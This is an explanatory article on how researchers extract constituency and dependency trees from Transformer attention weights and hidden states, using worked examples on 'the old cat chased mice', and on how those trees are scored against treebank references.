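# Inducing syntax trees from a model's internals to check claims about its learned structure

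## What does it mean to say that a language model has tree structure?

A syntax tree is a diagram of how the words of a sentence fit together. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of text, and in ordinary training it isn't given syntax trees. Since about 2018, researchers have built syntax trees from the numbers inside trained models and compared them with the trees that linguists draw. Tree induction means building these trees without training anything on labelled trees. Researchers offer the results as evidence that a model has learned the hierarchical structure of language, in which phrases sit inside larger phrases, as well as the order in which words tend to follow one another.

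The strength of that evidence depends on what "has tree structure" means. People use the phrase for at least five different claims, and an experiment that supports one may have little bearing on another.

### Two kinds of tree

A constituency tree groups the words of a sentence into nested phrases. The sentence *the old cat chased mice* contains two phrases, [the old cat] and [chased mice], so its tree in bracket notation is [[the old cat] [chased mice]]. Linguists justify such groups with tests. In their textbook chapter *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out that a noun phrase such as "three parties from Brooklyn" can stand before a verb, although a word like "from" cannot stand there alone. In the cat sentence, *it* can replace *the old cat* and leave a grammatical sentence, but no single word can replace *cat chased* in the same way.

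A dependency tree links each word directly to the word it depends on, its head, without grouping words into phrases. In *the old cat chased mice*, *the* and *old* depend on *cat*; *cat* and *mice* depend on *chased*; and *chased* is the root, which depends on nothing. The four links are called edges. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of edges on the path between them, so *the* and *mice* are three edges apart. This distance can differ a good deal from the distance in the sentence. *The* and *old* are neighbours in the sentence but two edges apart in the tree, while *the* and *cat*, with a word between them, are one edge apart.

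The two trees share some units but not all. *Cat* and everything that depends on it form [the old cat]. *Chased* and everything that depends on it form the whole sentence, so [chased mice] is never a unit in the dependency tree. Evidence that a model encodes dependency edges is therefore not by itself evidence that it encodes verb phrases.

Researchers score an induced tree by comparing it with a reference tree, usually from a treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with trees. Annotators typically run a parser (a program that assigns trees) over the text and correct its output by hand. The best-known English collection of constituency trees is the Penn Treebank. For dependency trees, the Universal Dependencies project has almost 200 treebanks in more than 100 languages (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Dependency Parsing*).

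A treebank also reflects choices about grammar. Jurafsky and Martin describe the grammar behind the Penn Treebank as "very flat", and a flat grammar makes [the old cat] a single phrase of three words. The toy grammar in the same chapter places [morning flight] inside [a morning flight], and following that pattern would add the phrase [old cat] to the cat sentence. Neither analysis is an error. Some sentences have two trees even within one grammar. In Groucho Marx's "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", the phrase "in my pajamas" can belong with the elephant or with the shooting, which changes the meaning.

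### Layers, hidden states and attention heads

Most large language models today are Transformers, the design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call standard in *Transformers*. A Transformer first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer revises every vector based on the others. A word's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. *Cat* starts with the same vector in every sentence, apart from information about its position, but a few layers up its hidden state also reflects that the cat is old and chased something.

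Attention heads carry information between positions. For each word, a head produces a set of weights that add up to one and determine how much information the word draws from each position available to it. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, with different weights.

BERT, a 2018 model that learns by filling in masked words, has a smaller version with 12 layers and 12 heads in each layer. Each of its hidden states is a list of 768 numbers. If every word counts as one piece, the cat sentence yields 60 hidden states and 144 five-by-five tables of attention weights, leaving aside the special markers that BERT adds to its input. None of these is a tree. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) makes the more general point that grammatical categories, derivation rules and parse trees do not appear explicitly in a model's weights and states. An investigator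 has to choose a procedure that produces a tree from them.

### From raw text to trained models

The idea of getting structure out of unlabelled text dates back to at least 1955, when the linguist Zellig Harris proposed finding the boundaries of meaningful word parts from statistics of what tends to follow what. Mark Liberman's *Latent trees*, on Language Log, shows that simple counts can also help group words into phrases. In a medical corpus of about a billion words, "sickle cell" occurs 10,561 times and "cell anemia" 2,422 times, which correctly suggests the grouping [sickle cell] anemia. "Rat bile" occurs 203 times and "bile duct" 22,366 times, which correctly suggests rat [bile duct].

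Grammar induction became its own field, first with programs that learned explicit rewrite rules and later with neural networks. According to *Inducing Constituency Trees through Neural Machine Translation* (2019), early networks that learned trees as a by-product of classifying sentences did not produce linguistically plausible ones, while those trained on language modelling or on reconstructing their input did better.

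Researchers then turned to networks not designed for parsing. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) surveys this work, including Mareček and Rosa's 2019 study of a translation model. In some of the model's attention heads, stretches of neighbouring words attended to the same position, and these stretches often coincided with phrases. Mareček and Rosa built constituency trees from these patterns.

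That step changed the purpose of the exercise. The goal of grammar induction is to produce a tree, so a better tree is a better result however it was obtained. A tree extracted from an existing model is supposed to be evidence about that model, so it matters a great deal where the structure came from. Liberman's counts are a warning because they show that much of constituency is already present in the statistics of text.

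### Five claims

The claims that people run together under "the model has tree structure" are these:

1. **Decoding.** A reader trained on labelled trees can read a tree out of the model's hidden states.
2. **Recovery without training.** An investigator can build the tree from raw hidden states or attention weights, with no trained reader in between.
3. **Tree-like computation.** The model's processing comes close to that of a system that builds phrases from the bottom up.
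4. **Use.** The model's behaviour depends on that structure.
5. **Specificity.** The structure is the particular one claimed, and it holds beyond the test sentences.

Researchers usually decode with a probe, a small model trained on labelled examples to read some property out of hidden states. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, used a very simple probe, a single matrix *B*. Training adjusts *B* until the squared distance between two transformed hidden states, ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖², comes close to the number of edges between the two words in the reference tree. The target is 1 for *the* and *cat*, and 3 for *the* and *mice*. Connecting all the words with the smallest total distance then gives a tree. Limisiewicz and Mareček report that the best layer of the larger version of BERT yielded 82.5% of the reference edges. Hewitt and Manning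 took this as evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry".

Constituency trees can also be decoded. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that linear classifiers recovered full trees from four models with high quality, and that accuracy fell only moderately on grammatical but meaningless sentences, where meaning can't help group the words.

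Hewitt's own blog post on the structural probe, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, is more guarded than the paper's abstract. We would like to know whether the model has learned syntax. A probe tests what the post calls a "proxy question": whether the model encodes syntax in a form that this probe can extract. Suppose a model's hidden states held only each word's part of speech. A powerful probe, reading them in order, could learn from labelled sentences that determiners and adjectives attach to the next noun, and nouns to the nearest verb. It would get all four edges of the cat sentence right, but nearly all of the grammar would be in the probe. Measuring distances between the raw vectors would give a wrong tree, because *cat* and *mice* would have identical vectors and be linked first.

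Recovering trees without training is meant to close that loophole. In *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* (2020), Kim, Choi and colleagues measured how much neighbouring words differ in their hidden states or attention weights and split each sentence where the difference was largest. They still relied on some labels, because they chose the layer and the distance measure by results on a validation set. They wrote that if the trees are close enough to the reference, "we can reasonably claim that the LMs resemble phrase-structure". The subtitle of *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency* (2023) makes a stronger claim, calling masked language models, such as BERT, "implicit parsers".

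Liberman's counting trick shows why a recovered tree need not reflect any phrase-building. In a hypothetical table of word pairs, "the old" occurs 5,000 times, "old cat" 900 times, "chased mice" 40 times and "cat chased" 5 times. Splitting "the old cat chased mice" at its rarest pair gives [the old cat] and [chased mice], which are the reference phrases, even though the table has no entry for "the old cat". A Transformer whose attention weights only tracked such counts would give the same tree.

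A failure to recover the tree also doesn't refute the other claims. Hidden states have to hold much besides syntax, as Hewitt's post observes, so something else may dominate the raw distances between them. A model could have a tree in a small part of its hidden states, and rely on it constantly, even if every untrained method failed to recover it.

The claim that a model's computation is tree-like is about how it builds its representations. In a bottom-up system, the representation of a phrase is a function of the representations of its parts, *m*(*s*) = φ(*m*(*s*ₗ), *m*(*s*ᵣ)), where *s*ₗ and *s*ᵣ are the left and right parts of the phrase *s*. Words outside the phrase do not enter the formula, so the vector for [the old cat] must be the same in *the old cat chased mice* and in *mice feared the old cat*. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in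 Transformers with Tree Projections*, test for this by searching for the tree whose phrase vectors change least when the surrounding words are hidden from the model. A good fit means that a tree-structured network could approximate the model's representations. The attention weights may still look nothing like a tree, and Murty and colleagues state that their method is agnostic about that.

A model's computation can be tree-like without affecting its output. Suppose the first half of a translation model builds a stable vector for [the old cat], but the second half translates word by word without using that vector. Overwriting the vector would then leave every translation unchanged. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, raise the same doubt about the whole literature on decoded trees, that it was unclear whether the trees contribute to language comprehension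 or are simply redundant.

The study tested behaviour. It gave people and chatbots one example of a shortened sentence, "She had an idea" turned into "she had", and asked them to shorten a new sentence the same way, without mentioning phrases. Both groups tended to delete whole constituents. On one set of matched sentences, ChatGPT did so in 87% of English trials and 43% of Chinese ones, compared with 93% and 97% for people. A small network given only word properties and positions did no better than chance after a single example. This is decent evidence that phrase boundaries shape what the models do, though in Chinese less consistently than for people. It does not connect the behaviour to any particular tree inside the model. Testing that connection requires altering the internal structure and checking whether the output changes.

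A reader commenting on Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025), a post about the published version of the study, objected that recognising a single constituent is not the same as representing a whole sentence as a nested tree. Constituents also tend to form units of meaning and to recur as chunks, so a preference for chunks could produce much the same deletions. The study included meaningless sentences as a control, but the reader did not think this settled the matter. The objection seems fair, and it bears on specificity, which is the question of whether the structure the model uses is a nested tree or some other kind.

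Suppose researchers disable whatever separates the words before the verb from the rest, and the model's predictions collapse on a thousand test sentences. The model certainly depends on a grouping. But if every sentence is built like *the old cat chased mice*, the crude rule "cut before the first verb" always produces the reference phrases. The rule and English grammar differ on *The old cat that chased mice slept*, where the grammar puts everything up to and including *mice* in one phrase and the rule cuts before *chased*.

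This has happened with real networks. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) cites a 2018 study by McCoy and colleagues in which recurrent networks, an older design, learned to turn statements into questions using a rule based on word order, whereas the English rule depends on hierarchical structure. It also cites Ahuja and colleagues (2025), who used the same training data with a different training objective and got the hierarchical rule, so the data alone did not determine which rule a network learned.

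### Who makes which claim

Designers of tree-building architectures, networks with a component that produces trees, usually report how well those trees match a treebank. *StructFormer* (2020) is typical. Its trees scored 54.0 out of 100 for phrase overlap with the Penn Treebank, compared with 39.8 for trees that always split off the leftmost word. The score shows that a tree emerged without labelled examples, but not whether the rest of the network needs that tree.

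Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, make most of the claims about decoding and recovery. They tend to claim slightly more in their titles and abstracts than their methods support. Developers of frontier models could make any of the five claims.

On some views in linguistics, hierarchical structure is the one thing a system must have to count as having language. Futrell and Mahowald quote Bolhuis and colleagues, who call language models "useless for linguistics" and contrast them with a human system that generates hierarchical structures recursively. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system trained on strings can still learn latent hierarchy, and that "LMs do represent hierarchical structure". Their evidence comes from behavioural tests, probes and, above all, causal interventions, so they are claiming that models use this structure as well as that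 it can be decoded. They are less specific about the structure itself, claiming only that it is of the *kinds* linguists posit and may not match any one theory's trees. They also grant that the models' latent parses can be wrong and do not always generalise as people's do.

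## How is a tree extracted from a Transformer's layers?

To extract a tree, the investigator first turns hidden states or attention weights into scores, such as one for each pair of neighbouring words or each stretch of words that might be a phrase. An algorithm then looks for the tree that best fits those scores. The main methods differ mostly in what they assume a phrase looks like inside the model.

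### Runs of shared attention

Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, studied the encoder of a translation model, the part that reads the source sentence. It has six layers of 16 heads, so every sentence yields 96 tables of attention weights. About two thirds of the heads showed the runs mentioned earlier, in which neighbours attend to one position. A run looks like a vertical bar when the table is plotted, and they called these bars balusters, after the posts of a staircase railing. They assumed that the words in a run form a phrase.

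A position spreads its attention over the whole sentence, so they first "hardened" each table, keeping only the largest weight in each row and setting the others to zero. Little is lost by this, because most of these heads put nearly all of a position's attention in one place. Every run from position *a* to position *b* then becomes a candidate phrase with the weight

*w*′(*a*, *b*) = Σₕ [ Σₒ *A*ʰ(*o*, *i*ₕ) / (*b* − *a* + 1) ]

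Here *h* ranges over the heads that contain this run, *o* ranges over the positions from *a* to *b*, and *i*ₕ is the position that those positions all attend to in head *h*. This weight is the average attention along the run, summed over heads. Short runs are more common than long ones and would dominate, so Mareček and Rosa divide each weight by the average weight of all candidates of the same length to get *w*(*a*, *b*).

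Two imaginary heads process the sentence *the old cat chased mice*. In the first, *the*, *old* and *cat* all attend to *cat*, with weights 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while *chased* and *mice* attend to *chased*, with 0.8 and 0.6. In the second, *the* attends to itself, *old* and *cat* attend to *cat* with 0.9 and 0.7, and *chased* and *mice* attend to *mice* with 0.9 each. The raw weights are 0.8 for [the old cat], 0.8 for [old cat] and 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 for [chased mice]. The two-word candidates average 1.2, and dividing by that average gives 0.67 for [old cat] and 1.33 for [chased mice]. [the old cat] is the only three-word candidate, so it gets 1.

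The last step is to find the best tree. Five words have 14 possible binary trees, in which every phrase has exactly two parts, and 20 words have about 1.8 billion. The CKY algorithm, named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger, avoids listing them. It starts with single words, works up to longer stretches, and stores the best place to cut each stretch. Mareček and Rosa score a stretch by

*s*(*a*, *b*) = maxₖ ¼ [ *s*(*L*) + *w*(*L*) + *s*(*R*) + *w*(*R*) ]

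where *k* is the last word before the cut, *L* is the part up to and including *k*, *R* is the rest, and single words start with *s* = 1. If single words also have a weight of 1, then [the old cat] scores 0.92, with its best cut after *the*. Cutting the whole sentence after *cat* scores (0.92 + 1 + 1 + 1.33) / 4 = 1.06, and the next best cut scores 0.75. The tree is  [chased mice]].

The method's assumption is less secure than its arithmetic. Mareček and Rosa observed that the longer runs often attend to a punctuation mark or a conjunction. In *When it rained, the cat slept*, a head in which every position attends to the next punctuation mark would pick out the opening clause perfectly, without any information about the clause's internal structure. They also warn that a position's hidden state already contains information from other words, and that later parts of the layer may not use a head's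 output. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) similarly warn, based on interventions in GPT-2, against interpreting a syntax-like attention pattern as the cause of a model's behaviour.

### Gaps between neighbouring words

Kim and colleagues look for the boundaries between phrases instead. They assume that two neighbouring words belong to the same phrase if the model gives them similar representations or similar attention distributions. They note that using attention this way presumes that a word attends more to words in its own phrase than to other words.

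For each adjacent pair they compute a syntactic distance,

*d*ᵢ = *f*( *g*(*w*ᵢ), *g*(*w*ᵢ₊₁) )

The function *g* extracts something from the model for a word, either its hidden state at a chosen layer or its attention weights in a chosen head. The function *f* measures how different the two results are. For hidden states *r* and *s* there are three options:

- L1 distance, Σ|*r*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|
- L2 distance, √Σ(*r*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)², the ordinary straight-line distance
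- cosine, which compares only the directions of the vectors. The formula in the paper's appendix is largest when the directions agree, so it has to be reversed to work as a distance.

Attention weights add up to one, so Kim and colleagues compare them using measures designed for probability distributions. The Hellinger distance between two distributions *P* and *Q* is √Σ(√*p*ᵢ − √*q*ᵢ)² / √2, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The Jensen-Shannon distance is √[(KL(*P*‖*M*) + KL(*Q*‖*M*)) / 2], where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL(*A*‖*B*) = Σ *A* log(*A*/*B*) measures how far *A* departs from *B*.

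The method builds the tree by cutting the sentence where the distance between neighbouring words is largest, then cutting each part the same way until only single words remain. In the cat sentence, suppose the model's hidden states are single numbers: *the* 0, *old* 0.5, *cat* 0.7, *chased* 1.6, *mice* 1.9. The distances between neighbours are then 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3.

1. The largest is 0.9, between *cat* and *chased*. Cutting there gives (the old cat) and (chased mice).
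2. Within *the old cat* the distances are 0.5 and 0.2. The cut falls after *the*, which leaves (old cat) together.
3. *Chased mice* has only one place to cut.

The result is ((the (old cat)) (chased mice)), the same tree as before. Only the order of the distances matters, so the values 0.502, 0.500, 0.503 and 0.501 would give the same tree, although a model that produced them would barely distinguish one boundary from another. Each cut is final. Li, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads*, criticise this greedy search because it doesn't consider all possible phrases before making a cut.

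Kim and colleagues also tried nudging the trees towards the shape of English ones, which tend to branch to the right. They added an amount to each distance that is largest at the start of the sentence and shrinks to zero at the end:

*d̂*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + λ × (average distance) × (1 − (*i* − 1)/(*m* − 1))

where *m* is the number of distances and λ, which they set to 1.5, controls the strength of the nudge. In the cat sentence the distances become 1.21, 0.68, 1.14 and 0.30. The first cut now falls after *the*, and the tree is (the ((old cat) (chased mice))), which no longer contains [the old cat]. This adjustment raised their scores on English overall, but as the example illustrates, the added structure comes from the investigator and can override what was in the model.

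Even without the adjustment, one sentence can have up to 348 extracted trees in a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. For such a model, Kim and colleagues consider 36 combinations of layer and distance measure for hidden states. Attention gives another 312, since they include the average of each layer's heads as a thirteenth head. Researchers therefore have to decide which tree to treat as the model's.

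### Influence between words

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, used BERT's training task of filling in blanks. To measure how much *old* matters to *cat*, they would blank out *cat* and record BERT's hidden state at that position. They would then blank out *old* as well and record the hidden state at the position of *cat* again. The distance between the two vectors is the impact of *old* on *cat*. In general,

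*f*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = *d*( *H*(*x* \ {*x*ᵢ})ᵢ , *H*(*x* \ {*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ})ᵢ )

where *x* \ {…} is the sentence with those words blanked out, *H*(…)ᵢ is the hidden state at position *i*, and *d* is the straight-line distance. Wu and colleagues also tried using the change in the probability of the original word, which gave worse trees. Repeating the measurement for every pair gives an impact matrix. The cat sentence needs 15 runs of the model, five with one blank and ten with two.

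Here is an invented matrix for it, simplified so that any two words affect each other equally:

| | the | old | cat | chased | mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | – | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| **old** | 2 | – | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **cat** | 6 | 5 | – | 4 | 1 |
| **chased** | 1 | 1 | 4 | – | 6 |
| **mice** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | – |

Wu and colleagues assumed that words in the same phrase affect each other more than they affect outsiders. Their parser cuts a stretch of words into a left part *L* and a right part *R* so as to maximise

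*F*(*L*, *L*) + *F*(*R*, *R*) − *F*(*L*, *R*) − *F*(*R*, *L*)

where each *F* is the average impact between words in the two parts named. A cut after *cat* scores 4.33 + 6 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 7.33. No other cut scores above 0.67. Repeating the procedure inside each part gives ((the (old cat)) (chased mice)) again.

The same matrix can produce a dependency tree. Linking the pairs with the highest impact, while skipping any link that would close a loop, gives *the*–*cat*, *chased*–*mice*, *old*–*cat* and *cat*–*chased*, all four edges of the reference tree. Wu and colleagues used two standard algorithms that also give each link a direction. Eisner's algorithm finds the best tree whose links don't cross when drawn above the sentence, while the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm allows crossings. They gave both algorithms the correct root word from the treebank and acknowledged that this might improve the results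 slightly. According to Limisiewicz and Mareček, Raganato and Tiedemann also took the root from the treebank in an earlier attempt to get dependency trees from single attention heads.

So the same set of numbers can yield either kind of tree, depending on the parser. Getting a constituency tree from BERT this way is no evidence that BERT represents constituents rather than dependencies.

Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022) also tested the assumption about phrases directly in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT’s Syntactic Competence*. If it held for neighbouring words, two neighbours on either side of a major boundary should have little impact on each other. They compared the impact between neighbours with the height at which the two words join in the reference tree. They expected a strong negative correlation but found a weak positive one, averaging between 0.15 and 0.30 depending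 on the direction of impact and the test set. The parser can still find the right boundaries because it uses the whole matrix. In the invented example, it cuts in the right place even though *cat* and *chased* affect each other more than *the* and *old* do. But the result does show that the simple account, in which impact drops at phrase boundaries, is wrong for BERT.

The parser itself was another source of structure. In the version that Wu and colleagues reported, each cut also splits off the first word to its right from everything after it. English grammar divides the clause *whose mice the old cat chased* into [whose mice] and [[the old cat] chased], but a cut after *mice* also separates *the* from *old cat chased*, so the parser can never return the correct tree. This design favours right-branching trees. Wu and colleagues included it to make the comparison with earlier parsers fair,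 and their score on the standard Penn Treebank test set fell by only 0.9 points without it. Kim and colleagues avoided it by using the plain cutting procedure described above.

### Choosing the heads without labelled trees

Most attention heads don't track phrases, and Kim and colleagues used labelled trees to find the heads that worked best. Li and colleagues proposed selecting heads from the attention weights alone, by finding the best tree for each head and ranking the heads by how well those trees fit.

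They give every stretch of words a cost, and low costs are good:

cost(*i*, *j*) = (*j* − *i* + 1)/*n* × [ inside(*i*, *j*) + minₖ ( cost(*i*, *k*) + cost(*k*+1, *j*) − across(*i*, *k*, *j*) ) ]

In one version, "inside" is the average distance between the attention distributions of two words in the stretch, and "across" is the average distance between a word before the cut and a word after it. *n* is the number of words in the sentence. A single word scores zero, and CKY finds the tree with the lowest total score. Li and colleagues average that tree's score over several distance measures to score the head.

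The formula looks complicated because simpler ones give useless heads high scores. With only the "inside" term, a head that gave every word the same attention distribution would score best, since all the distances would be zero. BERT has heads close to this, such as ones in which every word attends to the same full stop. Subtracting the "across" term fixes that but favors the opposite extreme, such as a head in which each word attends only to itself or to the word before it. The length factor at the front is a compromise that gives long stretches more influence, because the "across" term tends to dominate short ones.

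To decide how many heads to keep, Li and colleagues sort them by cost and stop where the cost rises most steeply. They look for this point only between the 30th head and the head three quarters of the way down the list, so in a model with 144 heads they keep between 30 and 108. They also offer the simpler option of always keeping 30. Each selected head then produces its own trees, and a final step merges them using syntactic distances. No step needs a treebank, so they could select heads on English and use them to parse eight other languages.

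This method assumes that a head carries syntactic information if it divides sentences into blocks, with similar attention inside each block and different attention across the boundaries. That is a reasonable guess, but the ranking tests for blocks, which can have other causes. The imaginary head that attends to the next punctuation mark would probably rank high. Li and colleagues looked at the attention patterns and report that "noisy" heads sometimes still ranked high, which is why their search starts at 30.

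### Word pieces and two-way branching

Transformers usually split rarer words into pieces, while treebanks annotate whole words. Mareček and Rosa keep the pieces as units and split the words in the reference tree to match, so that *vinegrowers* becomes a flat phrase, (vin- e- growers). Kim and colleagues average the pieces' hidden states or attention weights to get one value per word. They also tried using only the first or last piece and saw no improvement. Wu and colleagues blank out all the pieces of a word together. They average the impact on a split word over its pieces, but take the impact of a split word on other words from its first piece.

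These details affect which mistakes are possible. A method that works on pieces of words could group part of *growers* with the following word. Averaging the pieces of each word prevents this, because the investigator has supplied the word boundaries.

The constituency methods also force every phrase to have exactly two parts. A binary tree over five words always has four groups, counting the whole sentence. Under the Penn Treebank's flat style of grammar, the cat sentence has three: the sentence, [the old cat] and [chased mice]. An extracted tree must therefore contain at least one extra group. If it gets the other three right, the extra one is either [the old] or [old cat]. This group results from the binary format and may not correspond to anything in the model. Mareček and Rosa chose binary trees simply as a basic way to represent nesting.

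The groups have no labels either. Nothing marks [The old cat] as a noun phrase or [chased mice] as a verb phrase. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (2026) makes the related point that parsers built on large language models can induce trees without necessarily learning an explicit grammar of reusable categories and rules.

### Why there is always a tree

If the cat sentence is shuffled into *mice the chased cat old* and the model gives distances of 0.4, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6, the cutting procedure returns ((mice the) ((chased cat) old)). It would also return a tree for five random words or five lines of computer code, because any list of numbers has a largest member. If all the distances are equal, the tree depends on how the software breaks ties. Software usually cuts at the first one, which splits off the leftmost word every time and produces a purely right-branching tree.

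The other methods also always produce a tree, because none of them has a threshold below which it returns no tree. Mareček and Rosa's method gives a weight of zero to a stretch of words that no attention head marks as a run, but CKY can still use that stretch to complete a tree. Under Li and colleagues' formula, some tree always scores best, even if every tree scores badly. For dependency trees, a number for every pair of words is enough to connect all the words.

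Niu and colleagues fed random vectors to Wu and colleagues' parser in place of BERT's. On short sentences, the resulting trees scored 51.6 out of 100 for phrase overlap with the Penn Treebank, not far below the 58.0 for trees from BERT. They concluded that the algorithm itself contains prior information about what trees look like. Because the algorithm builds trees even from random vectors, only a tree's shape can be evidence about the model, and only to the extent that the algorithm would not have produced that shape anyway.

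### Newer models

The best-known large language models are decoders, which predict the next word and let each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, whereas BERT's positions can draw on the whole sentence. Perturbed masking therefore doesn't carry over directly from BERT to decoders. Blanking out a later word in a decoder can't change the hidden state of an earlier one, so half of the impact matrix would be zero. *Perturbation* (2026) describes a different technique for tracing linguistic structure, which similarly doesn't support decoders on tasks that depend on words to the right.

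Kim and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2, a decoder, in which each word can attend only to itself and earlier words. This restriction can produce a tree by itself. If a head spreads attention evenly over the available words, the first word puts all its attention on itself, the second puts half on each of two words, the third puts a third on each of three, and so on. The Hellinger distance between the *i*th word's attention and the next word's is then √(1 − √(*i*/(*i* + 1))), which for five words gives 0.54, 0.43, 0.37 and 0.32. The distances always shrink from left to right, so the cutting procedure returns the right-branching tree. In English, that tree shares many phrases with the reference tree, even though the head's attention doesn't depend on what the words are.

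In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) extracted dependency trees from two larger decoders released in 2023, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They took hidden states from layer 16 of 32, averaged them over the pieces of each word, and followed Hewitt and Manning's procedure without the trained matrix, using the raw squared distance ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² between words. In the earlier example with one-number hidden states, this procedure links each word to its neighbour. Three of the four edges are right, but *the* attaches to *old* instead of *cat*. Hidden states that give an ideal constituency tree can therefore produce a slightly wrong dependency tree.

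Diego-Simón and colleagues used these raw distances only as a baseline for trained probes, which recovered links far more accurately. The baseline matched the probes on the innermost clause of sentences such as *The cat that the fox chases moves*. The researchers suggest this is because the clause's subject and verb, *fox* and *chases*, are next to each other. If so, the raw distances may mostly reflect which words are close together in the sentence.

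Other recent work on decoders also relies on training. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits a separate probe at each stage of the model's processing. *H-Probes* (2026) uses probes to read hierarchical structure, such as that of reasoning steps, from models with 14 billion parameters.

For closed models, which don't expose their hidden states or attention weights, Liu and colleagues rebuilt trees from behaviour. They gave ChatGPT the same test sentence many times, each time with a different example of shortening, and recorded which words it deleted. In their illustration, ChatGPT shortens *John found the cat* 1,000 times, deleting "the cat" 530 times, "found the cat" 440 times and "John found" 30 times. The tree (John (found (the cat))) contains the first two strings as phrases and so accounts for 97% of the deletions, compared with 56% for ((John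 found) (the cat)). The CKY algorithm finds the binary tree that accounts for the largest share.

This method assumes that people and models delete whole phrases. Like the other methods, it produces a tree from any input, but the share of deletions the tree explains gives some indication of how well it fits. For both ChatGPT and people, the best trees explained about 80% of deletions, well above chance. The trees are therefore a fair summary of what ChatGPT did in this task. The method doesn't examine ChatGPT's layers, so it can't show whether the trees match anything in them.

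## How is an induced tree scored against a reference tree?

An induced tree rarely matches its reference tree exactly, so researchers use metrics to score how similar the two are. The choice of metric can change the result a lot. For example, several extraction methods produced the tree ((the (old cat)) (chased mice)) for *the old cat chased mice*, which differs from the flat reference [[the old cat] [chased mice]] only in grouping *old cat* together.

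### Counting shared phrases

The usual metric for constituency trees is bracketing F1. It treats each tree as a list of phrases, where a phrase is simply a stretch of words, and counts the stretches that appear on both lists. Precision is the share of induced phrases that are also in the reference. Recall is the share of reference phrases that are also in the induced tree. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and Emms (2008), in *Tree-distance and some other variants of evalb*, shows that it simplifies to

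F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = 2*M* / (*G* + *T*)

where *M* is the number of shared phrases, *G* the number in the reference and *T* the number in the induced tree.

Any two trees over the same sentence share its single words and the whole sentence, so researchers often exclude these "trivial" phrases. The reference then has two phrases, [the old cat] and [chased mice]. The extracted tree has both, plus [old cat], so its recall is 1, its precision is 2/3, and its F1 is 4/5 = 0.80. The right-branching tree, (the (old (cat (chased mice)))), shares only [chased mice] with the reference, and its F1 is 2/5 = 0.40. Counting the whole sentence adds a guaranteed match for each tree, which raises the scores to 0.86 and 0.57 and helps the worse tree more.

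The extracted tree loses points only for [old cat], an extra phrase that doesn't contradict the reference but is there because the tree must be binary. A binary tree over *n* words always has *n* − 2 non-trivial phrases. If the reference has only *r*, the highest F1 a binary tree can get is 2*r* / (*n* − 2 + *r*). For this sentence that is 0.80, which is the extracted tree's score.

In *A Generative Constituent-Context Model for Improved Grammar Induction*, Klein and Manning (2002) induced trees for Penn Treebank sentences of up to ten words. The trees scored 71 out of 100, where the highest possible score for binary trees was 87. Precision on two-word phrases was low, mainly because the system grouped adjectives with nouns inside longer noun phrases. The treebank doesn't mark those groups, but Klein and Manning considered them generally correct.

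One remedy is to count an induced phrase as wrong only if it crosses a reference phrase, meaning that the two overlap and neither contains the other. Mareček and Rosa used this rule to score their attention trees. An induced phrase *e* is correct if, for every phrase *p* in the reference,

*p* ∩ *e* = ∅, or *p* ⊆ *e*, or *e* ⊆ *p*

Recall is the reverse, the share of reference phrases that cross no phrase in the induced tree. The extracted tree now scores 1.0. The right-branching tree stays at 0.40 because two of its phrases, [old cat chased mice] and [cat chased mice], cross [the old cat].

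In *A Procedure for Quantitatively Comparing the Syntactic Coverage of English Grammars* (1991), Black, Abney and colleagues proposed scoring parsers by crossings as well as by precision and recall. At the time, the leading grammars of English agreed on very few phrases. The procedure, known as PARSEVAL, is the standard metric.

The non-crossing rule is lenient when the reference is flat. If the annotators had marked no phrases inside the cat sentence, every possible tree would score 1.0. *Parsing Algorithms and Metrics* (Goodman, 1996) scored one set of parses of air-travel queries under both rules. On average, 90% of the proposed phrases crossed nothing in the reference, but the parses contained only 76% of the reference phrases. Goodman also notes that the two rules give the same score when the reference is binary, because any phrase missing from a binary tree crosses one that is in it.

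Another remedy is to make the reference binary by adding phrases to it. This raises the maximum score to 1.0 but requires choosing which phrases to add. The extracted tree scores 1.0 if we add [old cat] to the reference, but 0.67 if we add [the old] instead. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) tried both right-branching and left-branching references on trees from GPST, a language model designed to build trees, and the scores differed by about 2.6 points.

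### Counting edits

Biologists compare evolutionary trees using the Robinson-Foulds distance, which is the number of groups found in one tree but not the other. The extracted tree is at distance 1 from the reference and the right-branching tree at distance 3. In the notation above the distance is *G* + *T* − 2*M*, so

F1 = 1 − (Robinson-Foulds distance) / (*G* + *T*)

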